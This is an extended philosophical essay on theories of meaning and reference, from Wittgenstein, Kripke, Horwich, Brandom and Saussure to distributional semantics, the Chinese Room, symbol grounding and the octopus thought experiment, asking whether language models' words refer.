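The slogan "meaning is use" leaves out Wittgenstein's qualifications. He makes the claim about many uses of the word "meaning", but not about every one. When somebody says that those clouds mean rain, for example, they are not talking about the use of a word. In the 1953 translation of *Philosophical Investigations*, the word "meaning" can be "defined" this way, while the 2009 translation has "explained", which is closer to the German *erklären*. A definition would have to tell us what meaning is, but an explanation only has to help somebody who is puzzled by the word. Wittgenstein then adds that we sometimes explain a name's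 meaning by pointing to its bearer, so he was not trying to separate names from the things they name. He also disclaimed having any theses in philosophy, though others later built theories on the slogan.

### Plus and quus

Anyone who says that use fixes meaning has to say which use fixes it. People have used any given word only a finite number of times, and those past uses are consistent with more than one way of using the word in new cases.

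Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to write number series. The teacher says "add 2", and the pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1000. Then he writes 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, but the pupil says he went on in the same way. Perhaps he naturally understood the order as we would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". All the examples he had seen fit that rule too.

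Kripke turned this into a general argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. (Everybody has some limit like this, and 57 is only an illustration.) Define a function called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Now somebody asks you for 68 plus 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that you have always meant quus by "plus", so you should answer 5 to keep using the word as you did before. Every sum you had done until now agrees with both functions. The sceptic asks what fact about you shows that you meant addition.

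You might reply that you learned a method, which was to put two heaps of marbles together and count them. But you have also used "count" only finitely often, so the sceptic can suggest that you meant "quount", which gives 5 whenever one of the heaps had 57 or more marbles. Or you might say that you were disposed to answer 125 even before anyone asked. Kripke replies that some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to give their sum. He also objects that a disposition is only a fact about what somebody *will* say, while a meaning is supposed to settle what they *should* say. Many people are disposed to forget to carry, for example, and we treat that as a mistake.

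Kripke's Wittgenstein concludes that no fact about you, considered on your own, makes it the case that you meant plus. He looks instead at when people say that someone means plus. A teacher accepts that a child means addition by "plus" once the child's answers agree with hers often enough, and corrects the child who says 5. Shopkeepers would stop trusting the sums of an adult who kept answering 5. The difference between going on correctly and incorrectly depends on other people accepting some answers and correcting others.

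But the community's answers are also finite, and they fit a version of quus with a higher limit. Suppose, too, that everybody in the community tends to forget to carry in very long sums. We would want to say that they all get those sums wrong, but they couldn't be wrong if the right answer were whatever the community agrees on. Kripke denies that he is defining the right answer that way, but then he has only described when people *call* an answer right, and hasn't explained what makes it right. Wittgenstein himself says that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it, and it's hard to see why this should be true of one person but not of a whole community.

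Other readers, including John McDowell, think Kripke neglected what Wittgenstein says next. After stating the paradox that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", Wittgenstein says that it rests on a misunderstanding. The mistake is to assume that we have to interpret a rule before we can follow it, since any interpretation would then need another interpretation behind it. People go by a signpost because they have grown up with a custom of using signposts. When someone runs out of reasons for going on as they do, they can only say "This is simply what I do." On this view, nobody who can add is choosing between plus and quus. This seems right as a description of adding, but it offers no account of correctness that someone outside the practice could use, and so does not explain meaning in the way that chemists explained valence.

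On both readings, a use theorist's account of "use" has to include people treating some uses as mistakes, not just their noises and movements. Wittgenstein notes that an observer who doesn't know the language can often see this happening, because people behave in a characteristic way when they correct a slip of the tongue.

### What "true" does in the game

The builders' four calls are orders, so the builders have no use for the word "true". B can obey "Slab!" or ignore it, but he can't sensibly answer "That's true." Wittgenstein also imagines a game in which A asks how many slabs are in a pile and B reports "Five slabs." The same words could be an order, perhaps in the same tone of voice, but here they are a report because of the part they play in the game. We can extend his example by giving the builders the word "true". After B reports "Five slabs", A counts the slabs and says "True",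 which has the same effect as saying "Five slabs" himself.

Wittgenstein takes a similar view of truth in the *Investigations*, where he says that "'p' is true" comes to the same as "p". Calling things true and false is part of the game of asserting, so we don't understand truth first and then use it to test what counts as a proposition. He compares defining a proposition as whatever can be true or false to defining the king in chess as the piece that one can check. The chess definition is correct, but check is part of the same game as the king, and a game in which players checked pawns would be a different game. A child can still learn to pick out propositions by asking whether "is true" sounds right after them, much as we find the letter after K by reciting the alphabet.

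Wittgenstein returned to truth in notes from the end of his life, which his editors published as *On Certainty* (new translation 2025). He remarks that "true or false" can mislead us because it is like saying that a proposition either tallies with the facts or doesn't, when we still need to know what tallying is. For "Five slabs" it is counting, and for "this slab is red" we might hold up a sample. For "the earth existed long before I was born" there is no particular test. Everything we treat as evidence supports it, and if someone doubted it, we would wonder what he would accept as evidence for anything.

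A correspondence theorist will object that this confuses what truth is with how we find it out, as does the argument that nobody can compare a belief with the world. "Red" can apply to red things in the same sense of "apply", however many ways there are of checking. Wittgenstein is open to this objection because he goes on to say that when we call a proposition true or false, we mean only that there has to be some way of deciding whether it is. Read strictly, that would be a problem for truths that nobody can discover, as Ann's love for Bob might be. The equivalence in the *Investigations* doesn't raise this problem, and deflationists have generally built on it rather than on the remark about deciding.

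### "Everything she said is true"

Paul Horwich made the equivalence into a complete theory in *Truth* (1990). He calls it *minimalism*. Its axioms are the instances of one schema:

The proposition that p is true if and only if p.

Horwich's axioms for truth are instances of the schema "The proposition that p is true if and only if p". Replacing "p" with "snow is white" gives one axiom, replacing it with "Bob is asleep" gives another, and so on without end. Horwich leaves out the instances that lead to contradictions, such as the one for "This sentence is not true". People accept the remaining instances without inferring them from anything more basic. According to Horwich, this acceptance explains everything we do with the word "true", and there is no further question about what truth consists in.

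If "It is true that Bob is asleep" adds nothing to "Bob is asleep", one might wonder why we have the word. Horwich's answer is that it lets us generalise. Suppose Ann has given a statement to the police. Carol hasn't heard it, but she trusts Ann and wants to back her up. Without "true" she would have to say: if Ann said that Bob was in the library, then Bob was in the library; and if Ann said that the door was locked, then the door was locked; and so on through everything that Ann might have said. "Everything she said is true" does the job in five words. When Carol later hears what was in the statement, she can reason like this:

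1. Everything Ann said is true.
2. Ann said that the door was locked.
3. So the proposition that the door was locked is true.
4. The proposition that the door was locked is true if and only if the door was locked.
5. So the door was locked.

Step 4 is an axiom of Horwich's theory. The argument doesn't mention facts or a relation between language and the world. Field's example of the friend back from Alabama works the same way. We use the schema to infer from the truth of his report that there was snow, while his eyesight and honesty explain why we should think the report is true.

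Minimalism has more difficulty with general laws about truth itself. One such law is that whenever a proposition of the form "p and q" is true, both of its parts are true. Horwich's axioms let us prove this for any pair of propositions we name. But Anil Gupta pointed out that they don't let us prove it for all propositions at once, because no collection of instances implies that there are no others. The clause for "and" in Tarski's definition gives us the law directly. Horwich replies that someone who is ready to accept each instance, and sees that the choice of instance makes no difference, will accept the generalisation. This is a plausible claim about people, but it is an addition to the axioms, so the schema alone is not quite enough to give us the general laws.

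### Keeping score

Horwich explains what "true" does but says little about what people are doing when they assert things. Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) starts with assertion. Brandom calls his view *inferentialism* because he explains a sentence's meaning by what follows from it, what it follows from and what it rules out.

When Ann says "Bob is in the library", she commits herself to that claim and to what follows from it, such as that Bob is indoors. She can't go on to say that he is out sailing without taking something back. If someone challenges her, she owes them a reason, such as that she saw him there ten minutes ago. She also licenses other people to repeat the claim and refer challenges to her. Carol, who is listening, keeps a kind of score. She marks Ann down as committed to Bob's being in the library. She also judges whether Ann is *entitled* to the claim, based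 on what else she knows, and if she has just seen Bob in the canteen, she will judge that Ann is not entitled to it.

A parrot can learn to squawk "red" whenever someone shows it a red card, perhaps as reliably as a person. Brandom thinks it still hasn't claimed that anything is red, because it doesn't treat "red" as a reason for "coloured" or against "green", and nobody could hold it to what it says. He doesn't think inferences alone are enough either, so his account also includes the steps from perception to claims and from claims to action, as when somebody sees a red card and says so, or hears that the light is red and stops the car.

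"True" has a modest role in this practice. If Carol says "That's true" after Ann speaks, she takes on Ann's commitment. The phrase gets its content from Ann's sentence, much as "he" gets its reference from a name earlier in a conversation. If Carol only reports that Ann thinks Bob is in the library, she attributes the commitment to Ann without taking it on herself.

Brandom describes all of this in terms of what people are committed and entitled to, and he doesn't think we can replace those terms with ones from physics or psychology. This lets him distinguish what people will say from what they should say, a difference that Kripke's sceptic showed is hard to explain in terms of dispositions. A physicalist like Field will still ask what commitments consist of.

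### Does agreement make things true?

Wittgenstein considers the objection that if use fixes meaning, and people's agreement keeps use steady, then agreement decides what is true. He replies that what human beings *say* is true or false, and that "they agree in the language they use". This agreement is in what he calls a form of life, not in opinions.

His comparison is with measuring. "The table is two metres long" has a use only because people handle a metre rule in the same way and usually get the same results. The objects must also be fairly stable. If lumps of cheese kept growing and shrinking for no reason, weighing them to set a price would be pointless. Once this practice exists, though, the table's length depends on the table. A whole village can agree that it is two metres long and be wrong, because the first person misread the rule and everyone else copied him.

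Minimalism also implies that Luke's text message is false. The axiom for what he wrote doesn't mention anyone's beliefs, so his claim would still be false if everyone agreed with him. People could change the language by agreement, though. If everyone started using "Peano" as we now use "Gödel", the words on Luke's phone would express a true claim, but not the one he made.

Brandom denies that the community is always right. Every scorekeeper distinguishes what a person takes to be so from what is so, and can do this for the majority as easily as for a single person. No one's score, including the majority's, counts as correct just because of whose it is. Critics reply that this shows only that speakers *treat* truth as independent of opinion. Brandom accepts that no one can stand outside every scorekeeper's perspective and say that truth really is independent of opinion.

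These theories therefore don't make truth a matter of agreement, but the charge is partly right in the case of plus and quus. If only practice separates the two, then practice helps to decide which claim people make when they say "68 plus 57 is 125". Meaning then depends on what people do, but some dependence of that kind is hard to avoid on any theory, since nobody thinks that the sound "plus" had to mean addition.

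### What becomes of reference

These three philosophers object to starting with reference and using it to explain how words are used. None of them denies that "Peano" refers to Peano, so the other common charge against use theories, that they abolish reference and leave only words and behaviour, does not apply to them.

Wittgenstein suggests looking at a language-game to see how a name is related to the thing it names. The relation may consist in an assistant bringing a slab when a builder calls for one, in the name being written on the thing, or in people saying the name when somebody points. He sees no reason to expect one relation behind all of these. Reference may then be too varied to be of any interest, but words like "slab" still refer to things, as Augustine thought they did.

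Horwich treats "refers" as he treats "true". Our whole concept of reference comes from accepting instances of a schema such as:

"Peano" refers to a thing if and only if that thing is Peano.

This looks just like the kind of list that Field complained about, but Horwich replies that he doesn't use it to explain anything. In his explanation, people's use of "Peano" first gives the word its meaning, and the schema then tells us what it refers to. This also answers one of Field's objections to lists, that they don't help us work out what would follow if people had used "Germany" for France. On Horwich's account, the word would have meant what "France" means and so would have referred to France. But Field's demand for an explanation now applies to meaning. We still need to know what about a word's use gives it one meaning and not another, and Kripke's sceptic has shown how much an answer would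 have to explain.

Brandom looks at how we report what people are talking about. Suppose Luke says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Carol, who knows that Peano gave arithmetic its best-known axioms, can report, "Luke says *of* the man who gave arithmetic its best-known axioms *that* he proved it incomplete." Luke may never have heard of the axioms, but Carol can use this description because she accepts that it fits Peano. From her report, other people can learn whose work they would have to look up to find out whether Luke is right. For Brandom, to say what a claim is about is to specify it in this way, so that people with different beliefs can check it and draw conclusions from it, and reference is what speakers keep track of when they do this.

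All three accounts start from words that already have a use. The schema for "Peano" gives the reference of our word, and it extends to Luke's only because his word means the same as ours. Horwich would say the two words mean the same because Luke defers to people who know more about Peano, and Brandom would say it is because Luke can be held to what he wrote. The ants' tracks have no use until a passer-by reads them, so there is nothing to translate and nobody to hold to a claim. A sentence from a language model is harder to classify. People repeat it, act on it and correct it, and to say what its words refer to, a use theorist has to decide how much of that activity the model itself must take part in.

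## Meaning as a place in a system of signs

Wittgenstein argued against treating words as names for things by describing what people do with words. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure had rejected the same view decades earlier, for a different reason. His *Course in General Linguistics* (1916), which two colleagues assembled from notes after his death in 1913, criticises the idea that a language is a list of words, each paired with the thing it names. This idea assumes that our concepts exist before we have words for them, so that learning French would only mean learning new labels.

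Saussure's basic unit is the *sign*, which unites "not a thing and a name, but a concept and a sound-image". He calls the sound-image the *signifier* and the concept the *signified*. Both are in the mind. Even the signifier isn't a physical noise, since we can recite a poem to ourselves without moving our lips. For "sheep", the signifier is the sound pattern that English speakers know and the signified is their concept of a sheep, while the animals themselves are outside the sign.

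Saussure calls the bond between signifier and signified *arbitrary*. Nothing about the idea of a sister suits it to the sounds of the French word *sœur*, and an ox is a *bœuf* in French and an *Ochs* in German. Speakers still can't choose their words freely, because no individual can change a sign once a community has settled on it.

### Sheep and mouton

Saussure thinks a word is more than a sound paired with a concept. He compares a word to a five-franc coin. To know what the coin is worth, we need to know that we can exchange it for a certain amount of bread and how it compares with other coins, such as a one-franc piece. Similarly, we can exchange a word for an idea, but it also has a *value*, which depends on the other words in the language.

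French speakers can use *mouton* for both the animal and its meat, while English speakers call the animal "sheep" and the meat "mutton". According to Saussure, *mouton* can signify the same thing as "sheep" but has a different value, because English has a separate word for the meat. The same thing happens within a language. French has *redouter*, *craindre* and *avoir peur* for kinds of fear, and if *redouter* disappeared, its content would pass to the other two.

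Saussure concludes that a concept is best characterised by "being what the others are not". He says the same of sounds, and sums up with the claim that "in language there are only differences without positive terms". This applies to signifiers and signifieds considered separately, but he calls their pairing in a whole sign a positive fact. He compares a sign to a knight in chess. If the players lose the knight, they can replace it with any other object, as long as they give that object the same value.

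A correspondence theorist can describe the *mouton* example without mentioning value, by saying that *mouton* applies to sheep and to their meat, while "sheep" applies only to the animals. Saussure adds a reason why "sheep" doesn't also apply to the meat. But he doesn't explain what connects either word to animals, because his theory doesn't go beyond the concept. This may not matter much to a linguist comparing French with English, but it matters a great deal if we want to know whether a word refers.

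### The triangle

In *The Meaning of Meaning* (1923), C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards complained that Saussure's theory of signs had lost contact with scientific methods by "neglecting entirely the things for which signs stand". They drew a triangle with the word, or *symbol*, at one corner, a thought at another, and the *referent*, the thing the thought is about, at the third.

The sides of the triangle represent different kinds of relation. Thoughts cause people to use symbols, and hearing symbols causes people to have thoughts. A thought may be related to its referent fairly directly, as when we look at a coloured surface, or through a long chain. When we think about Napoleon, the chain runs from the word to a historian, then to a record from the time, an eyewitness, and finally Napoleon. But the symbol and the referent have only what Ogden and Richards call an "imputed relation". The word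 "Napoleon" stands for Napoleon because people use it that way.

The triangle therefore includes the thing again, but the word's connection with it depends on a thinker. A language model trained only on text starts with just one corner of the triangle, the symbols. To get any further, it would have to derive something like Saussure's concepts from the relations among the symbols.

### Counting a word's neighbours

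Saussure didn't offer a way to measure value, but the American linguist Zellig Harris came close to providing one. *Distributional Structure* (Harris, 1954) defines a word's *distribution* as the sum of its environments, meaning the other words that occur around it and their positions. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" have almost the same distribution, except in sentences like "An oculist is just an eye-doctor under a fancier name." "Lawyer" shares some environments with "oculist", but people seldom say that a lawyer examined their eyes. Harris claims more generally that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution", which is now known as the *distributional hypothesis*.

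Here is a small example with invented numbers. Suppose we have some texts about farming and cooking, and we count how often each of four words occurs within five words of each of four nouns:

| | graze | herd | roast | gravy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sheep | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| goat | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| mutton | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| beef | 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

Each row is a vector, so "sheep" is (6, 3, 2, 0). We can compare two nouns by their *cosine similarity*. To calculate it, we multiply their numbers column by column, add up the results, and divide by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Because counts are never negative, the similarity lies between 0, when two nouns share no neighbours, and 1, when they have the same neighbours in the same proportions.

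The length of "sheep" is √(36 + 9 + 4 + 0) = 7. The length of "goat" is also 7, and the length of "mutton" is 5. So:

- sheep and goat: (6×6 + 3×2 + 2×3 + 0×0) / (7×7) = 48/49 ≈ 0.98
- sheep and mutton: (6×0 + 3×0 + 2×3 + 0×4) / (7×5) = 6/35 ≈ 0.17

The same calculation gives 0.86 for "mutton" and "beef". "Mutton" is much closer to "beef" than to "sheep", although mutton is the meat of sheep. If English, like French, had one word for both the animal and its meat, that word's row would be the sum of the two rows, (6, 3, 5, 4), which has a similarity of 0.85 to the old "sheep" and 0.67 to "mutton". Losing "mutton" would therefore change the place of "sheep" in the system, much as Saussure said.

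The calculation doesn't use what the words stand for. If we replaced each distinct word in the texts with its own number, the similarities would be the same.

Harris thought such counts could roughly measure how much two words differ in meaning, but not fully define what a word means. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had suggested the example of the oculist and the eye-doctor, doubted that distribution could track differences in meaning at all. Harris also knew that different meanings can have the same surroundings. For example, someone who says aloud that they bumped into a pole may have hit a post or met a Polish acquaintance.

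Papers on language technology often trace this method to a remark by the British linguist J. R. Firth, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." But Brunila and LaViolette (2022) show in *What company do words keep?* that Firth regarded a word's habitual neighbours as only one source of meaning among several. He had learned from the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski to start from the "context of situation", which includes the people and objects present when someone speaks, and he cited the later Wittgenstein. Harris, by contrast, wanted a complete description of language that made no appeal to meaning or history.

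Language models owe more to Harris. In the 1990s researchers compressed large tables of counts into shorter vectors. By the early 2010s they were using neural networks to learn the vectors, and today's models followed. Sahlgren (2008) argues that, on the assumptions of the distributional approach, such representations are complete accounts of linguistic meaning. A full record of a word's differences from other words leaves nothing out if its meaning consists in those differences, a premise Firth would not have accepted.

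### Conceptual roles

People who understand the words "sheep" and "goat" know that no sheep is a goat, and can infer from "That's a sheep" that the animal isn't a goat. We can't learn this from a similarity of 0.98 between the two words. Inferences like this one are central to *conceptual role semantics*, the theory that a concept gets its content from its *conceptual role*, the pattern of links between it and the other concepts in a thinker's system.

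The philosopher Ned Block, who developed the view in the 1980s, illustrates it with the equation f = ma, force equals mass times acceleration. The equation relates its three terms to one another without quite defining any of them. A student who has learned it can work out that doubling the force on a mass doubles its acceleration, even if she has little idea what mass ultimately is. A conceptual role belongs to an individual thinker, unlike Saussure's values, which belong to the language of a whole community.

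Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that models probably acquire some meaning in this way. People's concepts shaped the text they wrote, so the text contains clues to how those concepts are related. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring these relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. A network that assigns a high probability to people putting postage stamps on letters to get them delivered has learned part of the role of "postage stamp". Whether a particular model has learned such roles depends on how its internal states are related, so they think we can't tell from its architecture or training data.

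Piantadosi and Hill also argue that reference can't be what gives words their meaning in general. "Justice" and "wit" have no obvious referent, "aphid-sized accordion" has none, and "perpetual motion machine" couldn't have one. There is no King of San Francisco, but we can still reason that if there were one, he would live in the Presidio. Another country might make its postage stamps out of clear glass, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Piantadosi and Hill think we would still recognise these as stamps because of their connection with payment, letters and delivery.

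Some of these examples don't count against a correspondence theory. "Aphid-sized accordion" applies to nothing, but we understand it because we understand "aphid" and "accordion", which do apply to things. The glass stamps show that we don't learn "postage stamp" as a list of objects or a typical appearance. That is compatible with saying that "is a postage stamp" applies to stamps, because on Tarski's account a predicate can apply to things nobody has ever thought of. The examples show that a word or phrase can be meaningful without a referent, but not that a whole language could be meaningful if none of its words were connected to anything.

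Logical words make a better case for conceptual roles. Piantadosi and Hill point out that a symbol AND means "and" only if it gives the symbol TRUE when both of its inputs are TRUE, and FALSE otherwise. It's hard to see what else AND would need to have that meaning, whereas "Paris" also seems to need a city to refer to.

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role. Like colour, it is relevant to some concepts and not to others. Their claim that models have some meaning could therefore be true even if "Paris" in a model's output didn't refer to anything. They also think that the right relationships between concepts help to determine what a word refers to.

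### Do language models prove the structuralists right?

Some writers draw a stronger conclusion from the success of language models. In *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, the cognitive scientist Barenholtz (2026) argues that human language, like a model's, works by generating more language, along with imagery and coordinated action, rather than by pointing to the world. He imagines that archaeologists find clay tablets in an unknown script, and someone discovers an algorithm that predicts the text on the right side of each tablet from the text on the left. He thinks language models have revealed that our own language can be predicted in the same way. A model has no information about the redness of "red", only about where the word falls in relation to words like "orange", "blood" and "firetruck", yet it learns to talk.

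The claim that language needs no referent to work is different from the claim that language does not describe reality. Suppose the tablets turn out to be a grain store's accounts, with deliveries on the left and totals on the right. The algorithm could predict every total without any information about barley. But the tablets would still describe how much barley there was, and if a scribe had recorded a delivery that never arrived, his tablet would be false.

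Language models are good evidence for the first claim, if it means that a system can learn to produce fluent language from text alone. They are much weaker evidence for the second. One reason "red" occurs near "blood" and "firetruck" is that blood and many fire engines are red. In a comment on Barenholtz's essay, Phillip Hart objects that people learn and build the structures in language partly by using words to refer. Barenholtz could answer that this is only how the structures arose, and that nobody has to consult the world to use them now. But a sentence can describe something without its writer consulting it. The success of models also doesn't show that people produce language in the same way, since children usually learn "red" with red things in view.

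The literary scholar Leif Weatherby defends a related position in *Language Machines* (2025). He thinks language models create culture rather than simulate thought, and that they support the structuralist tradition descended from Saussure. On his account, language is first a cultural and poetic system, and only later a means of referring and thinking. This leaves room for reference, but we would still need to know what must happen to a system of signs before its words refer.

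### Changing your mind

The best-known objection to conceptual role semantics is that every change of belief seems to change every meaning. Suppose Luke learns that Gödel, not Peano, proved the incompleteness theorem. This changes the links around "Peano" and "Gödel", which slightly changes the roles of the concepts linked to them, and so on through his whole system. If the meaning of "Peano" is its entire role, Luke now means something else by it, so when he says "Peano didn't prove that", he isn't denying what he wrote in his text message. By the same reasoning, two people with different beliefs could never quite disagree.

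One reply is that only some links matter to meaning. Perhaps "sheep" has to be linked to "animal" but not to "Iceland". Philosophers have not agreed on a way to tell which links matter. The other reply is that meanings only have to be similar. Piantadosi and Hill point out that people's concept of water became richer when they learned that water is H₂O, but the concept already had some meaning before then.

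But similarity between two thinkers is hard to define. We could compare the rows for "sheep" and "goat" because both used the same columns. To compare my "sheep" with yours, we would first have to know that my "graze" matches yours, which is the same kind of question. In a 2017 experiment that Piantadosi and Hill mention, Lample and colleagues aligned word vectors from different languages well enough to translate between them, without using a list of matching words. It therefore seems possible to match two systems as wholes. This would help explain how Luke and his teacher can mean nearly the same thing, though we still wouldn't know what either of them is talking about.

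### Loving Bob, and seeing him

A second objection is that roles alone don't determine a sentence's truth conditions, or how the world would have to be for the sentence to be true. From "Ann loves Bob" we can infer "Someone loves Bob" and "Ann loves someone." These inferences would be just as good if "Ann" denoted Bob and "Bob" denoted Ann, but in the earlier example that swap would have made a true sentence false.

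Adding more beliefs about Ann and Bob would make the structure richer, but whether a rich enough structure could determine what its words refer to is a separate question. Block's solution was to give meaning two parts, a conceptual role inside the thinker and a relation to things outside. Millière and Buckner note that he was unsure whether a conceptual role is itself content or only helps to determine content. If Block was right that meaning has two parts, a language model could have much of the conceptual role and still lack the relation to things outside.

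Besides links between concepts, Block's roles included links from sensory inputs to thought and from thought to behaviour. The role that "Bob" has for Ann includes seeing Bob and walking over to him. Millière and Buckner observe that language models have neither sensory inputs nor behaviour in any straightforward sense. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that inferentialism, too, has to ground meanings in some interaction with the world.

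Piantadosi and Hill accept that perception and action would make a model's concepts more like ours, but they see no reason to call a system meaningless just because it receives only one kind of input. This reply is fair for "and", and perhaps for "prime number", but less convincing for "red". Many current models also receive images and operate software, so the objection applies less fully to them than to the text-only models of 2022.

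It is also unclear whether learning which words follow which amounts to learning an inferential role. A model may reliably continue "It's a sheep, so it isn't" with "a goat". People, though, *ought* to accept this inference, and they are mistaken if they reject it. Millière and Buckner ask whether a model's statistical patterns have this normative force or only imitate it. Kripke's sceptic raised the same difficulty about "plus", so it is a problem for accounts of human meaning too.

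### A call with no neighbours

Use theorists and structuralists both deny that a word's meaning is the thing it names, but Wittgenstein's idea of use is much broader than a place in a system of signs. When his builder calls "Slab!", that word is the whole call. A table counting which words occur together within each call would therefore contain only zeros, yet the builder's assistant knows to bring a slab.

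From a transcript of the builder's calls, we could count which call tends to follow which, and perhaps predict that he will want beams after pillars. But the transcript doesn't record that the assistant brings the stones. If the assistant had learned to step aside instead, "slab" would have a different use, but the transcript would look the same. Firth's context of situation would include the stones and the assistant, while Harris's distributions would not.

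Wittgenstein differs from Piantadosi and Hill more over action than over reference. They present him as more radical than themselves because they take him to give reference little or no part in meaning, but he allowed that "slab" signifies slabs. They agree that models lack much of what people know about the goals behind their words and the effects of what they say, but they think adding this knowledge would only enrich meanings the models already have. Wittgenstein's examples suggest that a system trained only on transcripts may have learned a great deal about how people use words without yet using them itself.

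## The case that language models refer to nothing

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that someone could handle the words of a language perfectly without knowing what any of them is about. He was responding to a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. For example, given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying, the program could work out that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't state this. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understands the story.

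### The Chinese Room

Searle imagines doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to pass out when he receives certain others, and he recognises the characters only by their shapes. The people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they call what he passes out answers. In time his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

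He also answers questions about stories in English, so he can compare the two. In English he knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers. In Chinese he knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". In a later article, *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle put the argument roughly like this:

1. Programs are purely syntactic, which means that they work on symbols by their form alone.
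2. Minds have contents, so that thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax isn't enough for content, because one can interpret the same system of symbols in infinitely many ways.
4. So running a program isn't enough for having a mind.

Searle held that brains are machines that think, and that any other thinking machine would need causal powers equivalent to a brain's.

Many of Searle's critics reply that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules and the scratch paper, and that the system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand a word of Chinese. Searle infers that nothing in him understands Chinese, but this doesn't follow. People's visual systems estimate distances from small differences between the images in their two eyes, yet most people couldn't do that calculation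 or even tell that it was happening. Searle makes a better point when he observes that his critics credit the system with understanding only because its answers are good, since the two sides disagree about whether good answers are enough.

Language models are neural networks, and Searle meant his argument to cover those too. According to *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019), he replaced the one man with a "Chinese gym" full of people passing symbols around, and argued that neither they nor the gym would learn what the symbols meant.

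His conclusion is about understanding, and it extends to reference only if a word's reference depends on whether its producer understands it. Suppose the man passes out a slip with the Chinese word for hamburger on it. The people who wrote the rules knew what that word refers to, and so does the person who reads the slip. Without the further premise, the man's failure to understand the word doesn't show that it refers to nothing. Not every account of reference accepts that premise. On Kripke's account, a name's reference passes from speaker to speaker along a chain that goes back to an initial naming, and someone who intends to use the name as earlier speakers did needn't know much about the thing it names.

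### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, a question he called the *symbol grounding problem*. According to *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024), he thought the meaning of the conversation with Searle's room was "parasitic" on the knowledge of the Chinese speaker outside.

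Harnad illustrates this with a person who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes the harder version, in which she is learning Chinese as her first language and so has no other words to translate into. Each word she looks up leads only to more words, and she never gets off what Harnad called the merry-go-round.

An invented dictionary with three entries shows the difficulty. It defines "mutton" as "meat of a sheep", "sheep" as "animal that grows wool" and "wool" as "hair of a sheep". A learner with only this dictionary can discover that mutton comes from whatever grows wool, but not what any of these things are. If she learns to recognise sheep, meat and hair, she can work out "mutton" and "wool" from the definitions. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) makes the general point that the regress stops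 once enough of the defining words are connected to things, and it asks how small that starting vocabulary could be. On this account, the connection is almost certainly a capacity to pick out the things by sensing and acting.

Harnad can therefore accept that nobody has seen justice or an aphid-sized accordion, as long as other words in the language are connected to things. Piantadosi and Hill's examples of words without referents don't count against him. To resist his argument, they have to claim, as they do, that a system of concepts could have some meaning even if none of the concepts were connected to things.

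Harnad was also more hopeful than Searle. As Mollo and Millière explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), he aimed his argument only at symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules, and thought combining symbolic systems with neural networks could solve the problem. But a network that receives only text has no more contact with sheep than the dictionary's reader has, so the same problem arises for its vectors.

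### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020) applied this reasoning to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They imagine two English speakers, A and B, alone on separate islands, who chat by telegraph over an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see either island, but it is very good at finding patterns, and eventually it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends. O also notices that some words appear in similar surroundings, as "sheep" and "goat" did in our table.

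One day O feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. A may well not notice while they stick to small talk. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how B's attempt went. O doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to, so it couldn't build the catapult even if it had the materials. But B used to reply "Cool idea, great job!" to messages with similar wording, so O sends that, and A is satisfied.

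Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon out of them. O has no idea what she means and can't help. This would reveal the deception to A, but the bear kills her first. When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

The story is meant to support an argument about learning. Bender and Koller call any observable realisation of language *form*, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the intentions people use them to communicate, which are about things outside language. Their argument is then:

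1. Meaning relates form to something outside language.
2. Some language models learn only from form.
3. Form on its own doesn't contain enough information for anyone to learn the relation.
4. So these models can't learn meaning.

Piantadosi and Hill reject the definition of meaning in step 1. Mandelkern and Linzen reject step 2 because the words in a model's training text already have a history of use. The octopus story is meant to support step 3 but largely assumes it. Bender and Koller simply say that O couldn't pick out a coconut and would be unable to help A when the bear came.

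O's failure with the bear is also a prediction about behaviour, and current chatbots are evidence against it because they can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. O may have failed because it overheard only two people chatting, whereas chatbots have learned from text by millions of people, some of whom wrote about bears. A defender can reply that the chatbot's advice is second-hand and that it still doesn't know what a bear is. That may be true, but then the bear attack is no longer evidence for step 3. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers in language technology agreed that a model could in some non-trivial sense understand language from text alone.

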